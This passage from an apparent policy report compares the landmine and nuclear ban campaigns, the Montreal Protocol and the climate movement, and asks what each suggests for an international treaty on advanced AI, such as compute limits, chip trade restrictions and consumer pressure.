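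### The same method applied to nuclear weapons

A federation of doctors, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007 and modelled it on the landmine campaign. When ICAN won its own Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, it had several hundred partner organisations in about 100 countries.

Disarmament talks had been stuck for years. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and in practice the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) do too. Under the NPT, five nuclear-armed states promise to negotiate disarmament, and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

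Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people. Red Cross officials and doctors explained that no country or aid agency could adequately treat the survivors of a nuclear explosion. Countries without nuclear weapons have little influence over military strategy, but they could speak with authority about fallout that would cross their borders. At the third conference, Austria pledged to work for a legal ban, and more than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge.

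In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. The talks followed the Assembly's voting rules, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. After only about four weeks of meetings, delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. It bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires help for victims and contaminated land, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

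| Step | Landmines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign founded | October 1992 | 2007 |
| Decision to seek a treaty outside the consensus forum | October 1996, Canada's invitation | December 2016, General Assembly vote |
| Text adopted | 18 September 1997, by 89 states | 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to 1 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications | 22 January 2021, after 50 ratifications |
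| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 75 |
| Important non-parties | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### What the landmine treaty changed

The landmine treaty's clearest success is the destruction of mines held by its members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that 32 have cleared all the minefields they knew of. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines estimated in 2025 that as many as 40 had stopped.

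Campaigners also credit the ban with changing the behavior of countries that have not joined it. At least nine of these countries, including China, Russia and the United States, declared a halt to exports at some point, and Egypt, Israel and Nepal stopped production. Between 1999 and late 2024, the ICBL did not conclusively document any transfers of antipersonnel mines between governments.

Not all of this restraint is due to the treaty. The United States suspended its mine exports in October 1992, the month the ICBL was founded and five years before the treaty existed. Most of the apparent fall in non-parties' stocks, from 160 million mines in 1999 to fewer than 50 million, comes from a new figure for China. The ICBL had estimated China's stock at 110 million until China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million.

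American policy has also changed from one president to the next. The ICBL took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after Donald Trump relaxed the rules, and removed it again in 2022 when Joe Biden prohibited production. In November 2024, Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, although the treaty barred Ukraine from accepting them. The second Trump administration has since reversed earlier limits, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that researchers found evidence that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, in Iran in March 2026, and that the White House would not comment. Three decades of stigma probably made it embarrassing for American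 presidents to use or share mines, but it could not stop a president who thought the mines were worth the embarrassment.

Russia has become openly hostile to the landmine ban. In 2023 it became the first country to vote against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2024 Major Findings* (2024).

Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, but have since risen. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, or 19 a day, half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. These totals include unexploded shells, which the treaty doesn't cover, and improvised mines, many laid by armed groups that cannot join it. Recorded casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, which the treaty was written to abolish, also rose, from 439 in 2020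 to 1,540 in 2024. There would presumably be more victims if members still had 55 million extra mines to lay, but the treaty has done little for people in countries that refuse to join.

### What the nuclear ban has changed so far

The nuclear treaty has not led to a comparable destruction of weapons because its members had no nuclear weapons to give up. Its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with 75 parties, 26 countries that had signed but not ratified, and 46 observers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. In 2017, 122 governments voted for the treaty's text, so many have evidently found ratifying a ban harder than voting for one.

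The arms race has meanwhile got worse. The president of the General Assembly told the conference that more than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain and the total is expected to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Supporters of the nuclear ban hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable, as the mine treaty did with mines. allAfrica (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged more countries to ratify it, saying that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons could guarantee that nobody would use them again. Supporters also argue that the treaty complements the NPT and the test ban.

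Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded its compensation law for people harmed by its explosions. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and communities near the test sites had campaigned for decades, and neither measure reduces the countries' nuclear arsenals. The parties agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it.

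The conference also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early-warning systems. Those states had not attended, so the call was at most a public appeal. NATO governments object that the ban puts far more pressure on democracies than on Russia, China or North Korea.

### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

No country left the landmine treaty in its first 26 years in force. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armed forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to withdraw, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat.

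The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) describes what Poland and Finland plan to do next. Poland alone plans to buy more than a quarter as many mines as the landmine treaty's members have destroyed.

| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire new stocks |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire new stocks |
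| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce one million from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers |

Some of these countries' armed forces had not thought they needed mines. Latvia's forces assessed the question in January 2024 and advised against withdrawal. Their commander said far more efficient weapons existed. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. Politicians may have wanted to show resolve to Moscow and to their own voters as much as to fill a military gap.

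The treaty's rules also gave the five countries a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while the country is at war. The five could leave legally because they were at peace, as the Landmine Monitor explained at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). Ukraine could not leave because it was at war with Russia, and in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty allows no suspensions, and Human Rights Watch considers Ukraine still fully bound. The wartime rule was meant to protect the ban when it matters most, but it makes waiting risky for a government that fears an invasion.

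Opponents failed to stop the withdrawals. Campaigners presented a petition with more than 80,000 signatures from across Europe, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement of concern. At least 22 member states objected, though the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the general reaction "relatively muted". Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, a margin that gives little sign that politicians feared losing their seats.

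Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, and Finland had hesitated for years because of its long border with Russia. Most other members had never had to sacrifice much for the treaty. Its rules held in countries that felt safe, but not in several that felt threatened by a neighbour outside the treaty. Lebanon is one exception, since it joined during a conflict. A ban that has lasted for decades may still never have seriously tested whether people would accept the sacrifices it requires.

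### How much public opinion mattered

A fairly small network of campaigners, doctors, survivors and diplomats did most of the work on both bans, and neither ban needed a mass movement. The campaigners knew what mines did to people because many of them worked with victims, and they brought survivors into the negotiations, as Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history* describes. The Red Cross lent medical and legal authority, and ministries in countries such as Canada, Austria, Norway and South Africa could call conferences and draft treaties.

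Public sympathy helped. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997, and her death the day before the Oslo talks opened brought the cause more attention. Because mines so obviously harm civilians, her visits probably made it embarrassing for democratic governments to defend them. But few if any governments seem to have feared losing an election over mines.

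Sympathy wasn't enough to overcome organised opposition in the United States. Williams was American, a Vietnam veterans' group had helped found the ICBL, and several retired generals publicly supported a ban in 1996. But the Pentagon wanted to keep its mines in Korea, and President Clinton sided with it.

The Netherlands is a similar case for the nuclear ban. More than 40,000 people signed a petition that obliged the Dutch parliament to debate a ban, and parliament then pressed the government to attend the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. In polls that ICAN commissioned in 2018, about two thirds or more of people in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted their country to sign, but none of the four has signed.

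These cases partly support the rival view, since a mobilised public was not necessary. But bargaining among governments and experts had just produced the weaker mine rules of May 1996, and an outside campaign had to keep demanding a total ban until a minister adopted the idea. *The Ottawa Process* argues that governments pick their campaigns, and that Axworthy's ministry chose this one "with one eye on future glory and the other on practicality". The campaign's organisation mattered far more than the size of its following, at least for agreeing a treaty text, but getting the strongest military powers to join would have required something more.

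### What the method could do for AI

Governments could fairly easily repeat the early steps of these treaties for AI by holding conferences on the potential harms of advanced AI, obtaining a mandate from the General Assembly and adopting a treaty by vote. Negotiators finished the text of the landmine treaty within a year of Canada's invitation, and the text of the nuclear treaty within seven months of receiving their mandate. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could also take this route, as talks on those weapons are stuck in the same forum that failed to ban landmines.

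Leaving out the holdouts makes a treaty faster to agree, but their absence would be a much greater loss for AI than it was for landmines. A mine harms people near where it was laid, so Angola gained from clearing its own land whatever Russia did. A country that forbids its companies to build superintelligence gains no such protection if an American or Chinese company builds it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear ban, in that many of its members would have little to give up.

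Members of an AI treaty would have commercial leverage that members of the nuclear ban lack. No nuclear power depends on foreign customers for its warheads, but AI companies sell their products around the world. If the European Union, India and Brazil refused to buy systems whose developers broke the treaty's rules, the companies would lose a lot of money. But those governments would have to decide whether to do without the best AI, and people who use it at work might object.

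Stigma also works best against weapons that armies can replace. Latvia's commander could name better weapons than mines, but the most capable AI has no obvious substitute. Banning a narrow use of AI would be easier, especially a use that many generals already dislike, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Monitoring an AI agreement would also be harder. The ICBL's researchers track compliance with the mine treaty through published information and a network of local contacts, without formal inspections. This works reasonably well because mines leave behind wounded people and contaminated fields, but training an AI system leaves no such evidence.

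A treaty among willing states could still be useful if it gave the United States and China a text to react to, or made them worry about their markets. But it would be fragile. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the mine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Members of an AI treaty without the United States or China would have the same reason to leave as soon as a non-party's systems began to look like a threat.

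## The ozone agreements

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Every UN member is a party to it, which is not true of the landmine and nuclear bans, and Jehn (2026) puts the reduction in the chemicals it covers at almost 100 per cent. American shoppers helped early on by buying fewer spray cans, but the later worldwide agreement owed more to American officials, chemical companies that could sell substitutes, and payments to developing countries.

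### Spray cans and the first ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, aerosol sprays. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier. But nobody had yet observed damage to the ozone layer, and an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

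Many Americans stopped buying the sprays anyway. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that demand fell by more than half. Figures from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggest a somewhat smaller change. According to its *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978), the CFCs released from aerosols fell by 41 per cent before any federal ban, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

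Shoppers were responsible for only part of that decline. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in aerosols, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out in October 1976, so some companies were probably preparing for a law as well as responding to customers.

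The law also depended on campaigners and scientists. The Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a ban in November 1974. The commission rejected the petition in July 1975 but granted it in November 1976, two months after the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's theory. From 15 October 1978, producers could no longer make CFCs for most American sprays, though some inhaled medicines and other essential products were exempt. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent.

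Giving up these sprays was easy because pumps and other propellant gases did the same job. The CPSC reported an EPA estimate that the ban might cost the aerosol industry $169 million to $267 million a year for four years but save consumers money. The boycott is therefore good evidence that people cared about skin cancer, but it provides little evidence that they would have made a real sacrifice to prevent it.

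Europeans were less worried, and their governments mostly settled for voluntary codes. Britain wanted to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a major CFC exporter. American concern also weakened. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known then what they knew now. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

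### From Vienna to Montreal

In 1980 the EPA formally found that CFCs leaking from refrigerators and air conditioners were dangerous, but the Reagan administration did not act on the finding. The NRDC sued, and the EPA agreed to decide by 1986 whether to restrict American CFC production. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, this gave the administration a reason to want a treaty, because without one only American companies would lose the right to use CFCs.

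In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC sprays. A ban would have cost it almost nothing because it already had one. European governments refused, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. Its members promised to take "appropriate" measures, cooperate on research and share information.

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public and made further delay hard to defend, although scientists were still working out its cause. In 1986 a major international assessment concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses, and DuPont endorsed an international freeze on emissions.

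Serious negotiations began in December 1986. The US Senate voted 80 to 2 for a prompt cut in CFCs of at least half, followed by virtual elimination. The Americans wanted a 95 per cent cut and the Europeans only a freeze, so they compromised on 50 per cent. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, more than 14 years after Molina and Rowland's paper but less than four years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

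### How governments tightened the limits

The Vienna Convention was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. DeSombre (2000) argues in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that this let governments start talking before they agreed on the science. They could then add limits as the evidence improved.

The Protocol has an unusual adjustment clause that lets two thirds of the parties vote to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. Originally, those voting in favour also had to account for at least half of total consumption. Since 1990 they have instead had to include a majority of each group, developed and developing countries. Six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes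 a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% of the 1986 level by 1998–99 | Freeze on three halons, gases used to fight fires |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | More CFCs and two solvents added; Multilateral Fund created |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | Methyl bromide and some CFC substitutes added; Fund made permanent |
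| Montreal, 1997 | No change | Trade licences to reduce smuggling |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | Gradual cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs |

When developed countries signed the treaty, they promised to halve their use of CFCs. Just over five years later, they had promised to end it by 1996. They relied on standing panels of experts who reviewed the science, the available technology and the costs. Some of these experts came from the affected industries. For example, oil and gas specialists who had studied alternatives to halons later changed how their own companies fought fires. The political scientists Sabel and Victor, whose work the International Science Council summarises, think people have paid too little attention to how the treaty's institutions encouraged such experiments.

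### How the trade ban and the Fund brought in reluctant countries

Developing countries had little reason to join at first. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than 90 per cent of the problem. But India and China alone might have accounted for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. The Protocol therefore gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person an extra ten years to meet the limits, and let them increase their use in the meantime.

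The Montreal Protocol also allowed members to trade the controlled chemicals only with other members, so a country that imported CFCs risked losing its supply if it stayed out. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join, because otherwise producers could move to countries outside the treaty.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade ban could change a country's decision. Suppose switching to substitutes would eventually cost a country 4 units, and its own cuts would give its people health benefits worth 1 unit. Joining would leave it 3 units worse off. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so without a trade ban it stays out.

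Members could refuse to trade with a non-member before substitutes are on sale. An importing country would then lose 10 units if all its CFC trade stopped, and proportionately less if only part of it did. A country that makes its own CFCs would lose at most 2 units, from lost exports.

| Country | Result of joining | Staying out when members have 20% of its CFC trade | Staying out at 60% | Staying out at 100% |
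|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | −3 | −2 | −6 | −10 |
| Producer | −3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2 |
| Producer offered 2 units of aid | −1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2 |

The importer stays out when members account for only 20 per cent of its trade, but joins once their share passes 30 per cent. Each new member makes it more expensive for the remaining importers to stay out. The trade ban alone is never enough to make the producer join. With aid, it joins once members account for more than half of its trade.

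Mexico was the only developing country producing ozone-depleting chemicals to sign the Montreal Protocol at the start, while China and India held out. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries help developing ones pay for the switch to substitutes. China joined soon after governments settled the Fund's terms, and India followed in 1992.

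The two groups of countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of each, so neither can control the money alone. By early 1999, developed countries had paid in more than $847 million, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. The money created an incentive to cheat. In 1996 China applied for a grant to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee then required countries to show that their overall consumption was falling before they received money to close or convert a plant.

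DeSombre worried in 2000 that large developing countries might still refuse to stop using CFCs or might demand ever more money. Their final deadline was 2010, and the near-total reduction since then suggests that most kept their promises. But scientists later noticed an unexpected rise in CFC-11, one of the banned gases, and many clues pointed to factories in China, according to The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol*. Scientists could detect the gas in the atmosphere even if illegal producers hid their factories.

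### Why the agreement succeeded

Sunstein's explanation is that the United States stood to gain far more from the treaty than it would pay. The EPA expected the treaty to cost the country $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits, about 170 times as much, mainly by preventing skin cancer deaths over nearly two centuries. It estimated that even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion. Such long forecasts are unreliable, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have been more than six times the cost.

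Ozone was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does best by letting the others make the sacrifice. The United States still needed a treaty, because other countries' emissions would eventually have overwhelmed its own cuts. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett, whose book is the source of many of Sunstein's figures, puts more weight on enforcement and on stopping production from moving abroad.

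The cost estimates don't explain the timing very well, because the United States had sought international controls since 1983. They mattered most in 1987, when they settled a dispute between the EPA and the White House budget office. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called a study by the president's economic advisers "a major break". Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, gives the most credit for the 50 per cent cut to a group of activist American officials who held out for an extreme position through months of opposition.

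DuPont's change of position made these officials' work much easier. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that a treaty offered the company new and more profitable markets as CFC profits fell, while the threat of American regulation made the CFC business riskier. DuPont also had its reputation to consider. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, the company had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making any CFCs that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard.

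Writers disagree about whether CFC substitutes led to the treaty or resulted from it. An article in Dialogue Earth says technical progress helped make political action easier long before 1987. But DeSombre writes that DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies needed a treaty to guarantee customers. Both accounts can be right, because spray makers had alternatives in the 1970s while makers of refrigerators and electronics mostly did not.

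### What the public contributed

The American public mattered most between 1974 and 1978. Consumers refused to buy CFC sprays, which made the sprays less profitable and encouraged companies to find other propellants. Those alternatives made the ban cheaper to adopt. Once American companies faced stricter rules at home, they had a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. Consumer pressure worked unusually well because households bought the sprays themselves and the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use.

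National spray-can bans proved inadequate, as Hammitt (2009) notes in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, and global limits followed only after the discovery of the ozone hole. IDOS's *World Ozone Day* calls public awareness critical to the treaty's success. That is plausible for the United States, where the Senate voted almost unanimously for the treaty. But European governments signed even though their voters had shown little interest for years, and it took money to bring in China and India. Experts and officials negotiated the worldwide agreement, largely as the rival view would predict, but American shoppers had helped create the conditions for it.

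The larger costs reached ordinary Americans only after the treaty was in force. A new federal tax made CFCs much more expensive in the 1990s, and converting a car's air conditioner to another gas could cost $200 to $800. A repairman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs* complained in 1994 that his customers couldn't afford the conversion. Some garages bought smuggled CFCs instead. By industry estimates, up to a fifth of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. If people had faced these bills in 1975, they might have been less enthusiastic about protecting the ozone layer.

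### Whether the same design could work for AI

Several writers have suggested borrowing from the ozone agreements. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the CFC phase-out as a precedent for an international AI body, and Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose a framework convention that would include some specific obligations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws lessons from the ozone treaty's scientific consensus, alternative technologies and aid to poorer countries, but warns that AI is developing faster, involves more kinds of actors and gives countries a more immediate competitive advantage.

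The ozone agreements depended on governments being able to measure what they were limiting. Customs officers can count AI chips, much as they could weigh shipments of CFCs. But a kilogram of CFC-11 always does about the same damage, whereas developers keep finding ways to train more capable AI with the same number of chips, so a limit on compute would need frequent tightening. An adjustment clause would help, although even six months' notice might be too long.

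Having few producers also helps. Five American companies made CFCs in bulk in 1978, and only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced AI chips. If the chip makers' governments stopped sales to non-members, a country that relied on imported chips would have a strong reason to join. China would have less reason because it can make some of its own chips, as it could make its own CFCs. The ban could hardly work without the United States, since American companies design most of the chips that other countries want.

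Finding a substitute for superintelligence would be much harder. Nobody has built an AI system that can do everything superintelligence promises without the same dangers. Specialised systems for medical research might provide some of the benefits, and companies that sold them could come to support a treaty, as DuPont did. Substitutes can also cause new problems. *MAGIC* describes HFCs as safer than CFCs. They are safer for the ozone layer, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to cut them only in 2016.

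The United States would also have less reason to act alone on superintelligence than it had on CFCs. It could protect its people from skin cancer for decades by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but if it alone gave up superintelligence, a foreign company could still build it. American and Chinese officials would each have reason to wait for the other country to act first. Rules to prevent accidents with a country's own AI systems are closer to the ozone case, because they would protect people at home even if no other government copied them.

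Someone who worries about a chatbot's maker can switch to a competitor in a few minutes, much as shoppers worried about the ozone layer switched from aerosol cans to pump sprays. But a boycott would pressure developers only if at least one competitor accepted real limits on its most capable systems and customers could tell which one.

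## The climate movement

Large majorities in nearly every country want their governments to do more about climate change, yet greenhouse gas emissions remain near their record high. Governments adopted their main climate treaty, the Paris Agreement, in 2015, so the school strikes of 2019 came too late to shape it. The strikers won votes for green parties, and law students started a campaign that obtained an opinion from the International Court of Justice. Neither the votes nor the opinion has made governments cut emissions fast enough to meet the goals they agreed in Paris.

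### What people want and what they expect of others

Nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries answered the Global Climate Change Survey in 2021 and 2022, as part of the Gallup World Poll. Worldwide, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more about global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight it, according to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*. The share was 78 per cent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 per cent in the richest fifth, whose emissions are generally higher.

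These answers were linked to actual giving. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give the 1 per cent donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity. Still, a single donation is much easier to make than a monthly payment.

People also badly underestimated their compatriots' willingness to give the money. On average they guessed that 43 per cent would, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Officials at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly did no better. The 191 people surveyed there put the worldwide figure at 37 per cent on average, according to *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*. At least 24 of them were active negotiators, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Policymakers underestimate public support*.

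Correcting this mistake might increase support. For each extra percentage point of support that people expected from others, their own probability of contributing was 0.46 points higher. If expecting more support makes people more willing to contribute, closing the 26-point gap would raise that probability by about 12 points (26 × 0.46). But people may instead assume that others think as they do, in which case telling them the true figure would have less effect.

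The UN Development Programme's latest global poll found similar enthusiasm. Its pollsters phoned random numbers and interviewed more than 73,000 people in 77 countries with 87 per cent of the world's population. According to UNDP's *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments* (2024), 80 per cent wanted their country to strengthen its climate commitments, and 86 per cent wanted countries to work together on climate despite their other disagreements. Support for stronger commitments was 73 per cent in China and 66 per cent in both the United States and Russia.

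The poll's question about commitments didn't mention a price, so it was easy to say yes. *Peoples' Climate Vote 2024*, the full report on the poll (Flynn, Tovar Jardon and colleagues, 2024), found that 49 per cent of people thought their country was already doing well on climate change, and 82 per cent of those still wanted stronger commitments. Over half of people thought about climate change at least weekly, but a politician can't tell from that whether they would base their vote on it.

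### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a Swedish 15-year-old, began skipping school to protest outside her country's parliament. Students elsewhere copied her and formed a movement called Fridays for Future. Its biggest week was 20 to 27 September 2019, when organisers counted 7.6 million people at more than 6,100 events in 185 countries, according to *7 million people demand action after week of climate strikes*. Even if that count is right, only about 0.1 per cent of the world's population took part.

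In New Zealand, organisers estimated that 170,000 people joined the September march, or 3.5 per cent of the population, the share that activists often treat as a guarantee of success. About six weeks later, Parliament passed a law setting a target of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. But the government had introduced the bill in May, so the march can have done little more than speed it up or protect it from amendments.

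Researchers have studied the strikes most closely in Germany. *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county had joined nearly 4,000 protests, then compared changes in the Green Party's vote share. The Greens gained about 0.76 percentage points more where participation was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between counties.

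Counties that were already becoming greener might have had bigger protests, so Fabel and colleagues also looked at rain on the day of the first global strike, because rain kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. This method gave a smaller estimate of 0.43 points. According to the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, the protests account for about 0.45 of the 6.3 points that the Greens gained in elections from 2019 to 2021. The effect appeared only among people with children of about the protesters' age, which suggests that teenagers persuaded their parents.

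The rise in salience was far larger. During 2019, the share of Germans who named the environment as one of the country's most pressing problems rose from around 10 per cent to almost 60 per cent. Other events probably contributed, but no campaign on AI has been followed by a comparable rise. The rise didn't last, because the pandemic stopped the mass marches in 2020 and gave people a more urgent worry.

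Germany's strikers also had some success in court. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in a case brought by plaintiffs including young activists that the government's climate policies were insufficient. Within months, parliament moved the country's target for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2050 to 2045. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling among the events that followed the protests, but the judges based their decision on the constitution, so nobody can say how much the protests influenced them.

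A later German group, Last Generation, blocked roads and sprayed buildings with orange paint, often with about ten people. Clean Energy Wire reports that politicians, the media and the public reacted mainly negatively. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) compared people interviewed just before and just after 29 of these protests and found no significant effect on environmental concern or support for the Greens. The estimates are imprecise, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Concern rose a day or two before the protests, perhaps because the same news stories worried the public and prompted activists to act. A study that compared only monthly averages could easily have attributed this rise to the protests.

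### The fuel tax in France

Support for climate action is weakest when people have to pay for it. France planned to raise its fuel taxes in January 2019, by 6.5 cents a litre for diesel and 2.9 cents for petrol. On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests protested around the country, many of them blocking roads. The government cancelled the increase 18 days later and froze its carbon tax for years.

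France's planned diesel tax increase was small compared with the 1 per cent of income that people tell pollsters they would pay. A driver who used 1,000 litres a year would have paid 65 euros more, whereas 1 per cent of a 30,000-euro household income is 300 euros. But fuel prices had already gone up, people outside the cities often had no alternative to driving, and President Macron had recently cut taxes on the wealthy. Many protesters objected to paying for the climate when richer people seemed to be paying less.

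The yellow vest protests reversed a national policy in under three weeks, while a year of school strikes produced mostly gradual changes. The yellow vests wanted the government to drop one measure, which it could do quickly, but the students wanted changes to energy, transport and farming that would take decades. Public buy-in for an AI treaty has to be deep enough to get the treaty signed and then to survive a revolt like that of the yellow vests.

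### How the Paris Agreement works

Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge, but it must submit a new one every five years, make each more ambitious than the last, and report on its progress. Governments also assess their combined progress every five years in a "global stocktake", next due in 2028, according to the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. But the treaty doesn't legally oblige a country to achieve its pledge, and its compliance committee can't punish anyone.

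Governments chose this design because they had failed to agree on stricter ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for developed countries only. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement, and the United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and faced no penalty. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding successor. China and India would not accept binding caps on their growing economies, and no American president could expect to get the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify a treaty.

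The Paris text therefore had to suit countries that could win approval at home for only a narrow range of agreements. On the last day, the American delegation noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies. The organisers changed the word to "should", which let President Obama join without seeking the Senate's approval. The treaty entered into force less than 11 months after its adoption, and nearly every country joined.

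A US president can join or leave the Paris Agreement without the Senate's approval. The United States left under Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. The agreement has no penalties, so only voters, courts and disapproval from other governments can hold a country to its pledge. In UNDP's poll, 66 per cent of respondents in the United States wanted stronger commitments, but that support did not keep the country in the agreement.

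### Emissions and pledges in 2026

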